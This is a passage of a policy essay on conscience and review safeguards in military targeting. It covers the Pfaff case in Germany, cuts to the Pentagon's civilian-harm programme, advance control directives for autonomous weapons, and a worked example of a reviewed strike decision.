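The best-known legal protection for a soldier who objects to working on software came out of the Iraq war. Florian Pfaff, a major in the German army, was helping to develop a program to integrate the armed forces' computer networks, according to The Week's *A soldier’s right to disobey*. After the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003, he worried that his work might support a war he thought illegal.

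Hebeler writes in *Der Widerstreit von Gehorsamspflicht und Gewissensfreiheit des Soldaten*, a commentary on the case, that Pfaff consulted a chaplain, an army doctor, parliament's commissioner for the armed forces and his own superior before refusing. He wanted to find out whether he was completely wrong. The superior could not rule out that the software would support German involvement in the war, and would not discuss whether the war was legal.

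Pfaff refused two orders in April 2003. He had a psychiatric examination, which found no illness. Hebeler says Pfaff sought the examination himself. The Humanistische Union, a civil-liberties group sympathetic to Pfaff, says his superiors then ordered him to stop examining whether he was taking part in a crime. A military court demoted him to captain. Schultz adds in *Was the War on Iraq Illegal?* that the military's lawyer appealed too, because he wanted Pfaff out of the army.

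On 21 June 2005 the Federal Administrative Court acquitted Pfaff. German law requires soldiers to carry out orders "conscientiously", and the court took this to mean that a soldier must think while obeying. Narr's campaign pamphlet *Von der Pflicht zum Frieden und der Freiheit zum Ungehorsam* (2006) quotes the judges' statement that the law does not demand "blind" or "unconditional" obedience. The court asked whether Pfaff's decision was serious, deep and binding on him, not whether he was right. It still spent nearly thirty pages on its grave concerns about the war's legality, a discussion Hebeler considers unnecessary.

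The ruling required soldiers to raise a conflict of conscience promptly, and not at a moment chosen to cause trouble. It required superiors to take the conflict seriously, tell the soldier the relevant facts and look for other work the soldier could do. Major Pfaff's superiors had said that questions about the war's legality were outside their competence, but the court found that answering them was part of their job. Hebeler thinks bad personnel management decided the case, since the army might have avoided it by moving Pfaff to a different project.

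The ministry tried to limit the damage through internal guidance. According to Humanistische Union's *Ein Ministerium windet sich* (2007), the guidance required soldiers to show some probability of future harm, not just a possibility. This is reasonable in principle, because almost any software might one day help somebody do wrong. But it favours those who know how the army will use the program, and the developer is seldom one of them.

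Pfaff's position was closer to that of the engineer who built the ranking program than to the captain's. He had weeks to think, and another officer could take over his work. The ruling also protects sincerity, which makes it poorly suited to targeting. It may cover a soldier with a deep but mistaken moral conviction, but not an analyst who says that a photograph is too old, because the analyst has no conflict of conscience. The analyst needs a rule that superiors may not punish professional disagreement.

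### Armies that expect subordinates to think

Mission command, which lets subordinates choose the means, works only if superiors explain the purpose, train subordinates to act on it and forgive some honest mistakes. A captain who knows why the commander wants a warehouse destroyed can tell when the reason no longer applies. Devitt mentions the battle of Goose Green in the 1982 Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led British troops to disaster.

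Targeting software can strengthen or weaken independent judgement. It can give a captain the same information the general has, but a general who sees every vehicle on a screen may be tempted to direct each one.

Mission command offers much less protection against a bad goal. The armies of Nazi Germany practised it with great skill, and many of their soldiers used their initiative to commit crimes.

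West Germany founded its new army, the Bundeswehr, in 1955 with that history in mind. Its leadership doctrine, *Innere Führung* ("inner leadership"), treats the soldier as a "citizen in uniform" who keeps a citizen's rights as far as service allows. Superiors should lead by explaining, soldiers study politics and law as well as tactics, and any soldier can complain directly to parliament's commissioner. Under German law, soldiers commit no offence by disobeying an order that violates human dignity or serves no official purpose, and they must not obey an order to commit a crime.

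Elßner, writing in the army's fiftieth year, described the soldier's place in civic society as an essential feature of the Bundeswehr. He also noted that the Bundeswehr's change from a purely defensive force to one that could operate worldwide had altered the soldier's job, and that the right to refuse on grounds of conscience had been criticised.

Pfaff's case is evidence both for and against the doctrine that soldiers should think about their orders. He knew whom to ask, and a court eventually upheld his right to refuse, but the superiors who should have explained the order to him did not. The doctrine still depends on officers who are willing to discuss orders with their subordinates.

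### How the Pentagon's safeguards lapsed

In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, with 133 actions under 11 objectives. It hired specialists, set up a centre of expertise and began to build a database of incidents. The DoD Inspector General's review, dated 13 May 2026, found that by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. It had not fully completed any of them by the deadline at the end of September 2025.

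In February 2025, the acting policy chief and the secretary of the Army each proposed large cuts. As of April 2026, the defense secretary had announced no decision on either proposal, but the programme had largely stopped. The steering committee had not met since December 2024. The Army halted funding for red-team instructors and for the database, which was due to start work on 1 October 2025. One regional or functional command had shed most of its specialists by March 2025, and an official at another said the command did not want to spend money on something that might soon change.

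Congress still required a policy on civilian casualties and a centre to support it, but this legal requirement did little without money and people. The DoD Inspector General concluded that the Pentagon might no longer comply with the policy.

The programme was also weak before the cuts. Hiring was slow, and the committee took until December 2024 to say which offices were responsible for which actions. It also relied on offices to report their own progress. Military Times' *Pentagon says no civilians killed in US military operations in 2022* (2024) describes an earlier audit by Congress's watchdog in which officials did not know what would count as improvement under the plan, and a safeguard is easier to cut if nobody can show what it achieves.

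Almost everyone involved disputes some of this account. The Joint Staff, which supports the military's most senior officers, rejected several of the criticisms and maintained that the department still met its legal duties. The Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, suggested at a House hearing that some of the disruption came from reorganisation (Military Times, *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*, 2026). A former chief of harm assessments, by contrast, told The Intercept (2026) that the review was a "whitewash" that played down the damage. Just Security notes doubts about the watchdog's political independence after the administration dismissed the previous inspector general. These doubts do little to help the Pentagon's case, because political pressure would more probably have softened the findings than made them harsher.

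The commanders who would have had to work under the safeguards did not want them to lapse. Fadel and Bowman report that when the Pentagon polled its top commanders, all of them opposed the cuts and said that the programme helped them do their jobs. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) gives the same account. The number of specialists fell from more than 150 to about two dozen. A proposal in late August would bring it back to about 70, but Hegseth had not yet approved it.

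Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon also developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. It may well help the two dozen remaining staff get through more cases, but it would be a poor substitute for the staff who were cut if it drew on the same records as the targeting software.

A required review step is harder to eliminate than an office that advises planners, because strikes can continue without the office, while somebody has to remove the requirement openly. If the software will not release an order until a second reviewer has answered, a commander who fires the reviewers also stops the strikes. The extra vetting step that might have caught the mistake at Minab was reportedly optional.

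### Limits fixed in advance

Some autonomous weapons act too fast for people to follow, or work out of contact for days. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive" for these weapons, a document written before use that sets out what the system may do. She modelled it on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would refuse, in case they later cannot decide for themselves.

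A commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. They would run the system in simulation, slowed down or sped up as needed so that people could follow and question its choices. The directive would then state, among other things, the terrain and weather the system can handle, the missions it may perform, the risks the commander accepts, who is responsible for which functions and what records the machine must keep.

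For a drone that targets weapons stores, the directive might permit attacks only on buildings that two people have reviewed, forbid attacks if anyone is in the yard, and expire at dusk. The person who launches the drone could weigh those limits calmly. Devitt adds that commanders cannot be morally responsible for what they sign if they receive only part of the relevant information, a condition that suits the whole chain of command.

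van Diggelen and colleagues explain the main trade-off. People who decide in advance have more time to think but know less about the situation, while people who decide on the spot know more but may have only seconds. They recommend combining the two, so that a person settles as much as possible beforehand and can still make late changes. A drone that still has a radio link should therefore report what it has found and wait.

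Devitt acknowledges that advance care directives have helped some patients, but that plenty of evidence shows they often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illness changes quickly and people cannot foresee their choices. War is at least as unpredictable. She answers that a machine will stay within its limits, whereas a patient may change their mind. That is reassuring unless the limits are wrong, in which case it is alarming. The comparison also fails on consent, because patients accept risks to their own bodies, while a commander accepts risks on behalf of families living nearby.

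### An enemy that does not pause

All of these measures take time or people, and an enemy may not adopt them. Nalin and Tripodi (2023), in *Future Warfare and Responsibility Management in the AI-based Military Decision-making Process*, expect future battles to be fought on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks at once, and to move faster than people can make decisions. They discuss other researchers' objection that moving troops and munitions often takes longer than deciding where to send them, but point out that headquarters have to keep making decisions after the troops set off.

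Each argument applies to some targets. Staff can check a warehouse while a crew loads the aircraft, so the main burden is staffing. If a rocket launcher is firing on a town, an hour's check may lead to more deaths than it prevents. A ship under missile attack needs limits set in advance.

An army could set lighter checks for urgent targets. Commanders might then call every target urgent, so somebody should decide which kinds qualify before the fighting starts and count how often commanders use the exception. The enemy may still learn the categories and exploit them. If an army loses because its checks slowed it down, those checks may protect nobody. An army fighting for its country's survival has a much stronger case for relaxing them than one that chose when to attack.

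The worry about discipline is also serious. Soldiers who expect reasons may hesitate when a sergeant has no time to explain, and a soldier who refuses leaves the job to a comrade. Most of the measures avoid these problems because they apply before an order is given, when an analyst who disagrees is doing the job, not disobeying. The German courts have not made refusal easy either. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *Entfernung aus dem Dienstverhältnis* (2025), a ruling by the court that acquitted Pfaff, upheld the dismissal of a soldier who had repeatedly refused COVID-19 vaccination orders. The constitutional provisions listed in the ruling concern bodily integrity and free expression, so the ruling does not directly narrow the protection of conscience.

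The hardest objection to answer is that people will turn any safeguard into a formality. Reviewers can type "weapons store" into the first box without reading, and the second signer can copy the first signer's answer. An empty safeguard may be worse than none, because the captain will trust a signed form more than an unsigned form.

Airport software tests screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A targeting staff could test its reviewers in the same way, by planting files that contain a known mistake. If reviewers reject only ten of fifty planted files, they are catching a fifth of the planted errors, and the commander should see that figure next to their signatures. The test measures only how well reviewers catch the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant. The software must also remove the planted files before the list goes any further, so that none of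 them leads to a strike.

### The warehouse file with these measures in place

On Monday the program nominates the warehouse as a target. The analyst reads the file without seeing the program's score and writes "depot, perhaps grain, unsure". The program then shows its score, 90%. The analyst is inclined to defer to it, but the first answer stays in the log and triggers a review by a second analyst. The second analyst cannot settle the question from old pictures either and asks for a drone to watch the building overnight.

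Suppose, with invented numbers, that guards appear at 60% of weapons stores at night and at 10% of other buildings. The drone detects no guards. The odds that the building is a weapons store fall from 9:1 to 4:1 (9 × 0.4 / 0.9), which leaves a one in five chance that it is something else. The outside lawyer asks whether that is good enough, with families living next door. The commander thinks it is, writes down why, and approves the strike.

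The captain's order now includes the odds, the date of the drone's visit and the commander's reason. On the live video, people are carrying bedding inside. If that is again ten times as likely at a building that is not a weapons store, the odds that this one is a weapons store drop to two to five. The captain holds fire and reports it. The log shows that two analysts had doubts before the captain did, which makes it harder to call the captain a coward.

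All this has taken up some of the analysts' time and a night of drone time, and has caused a day's delay. If the building was full of rockets after all and the enemy moved them out that night, people may die because of the delay, and the log will show who asked for it. Some analysts will remember that the next time they are unsure, so the protection has to cover honest objections that turn out to be wrong.
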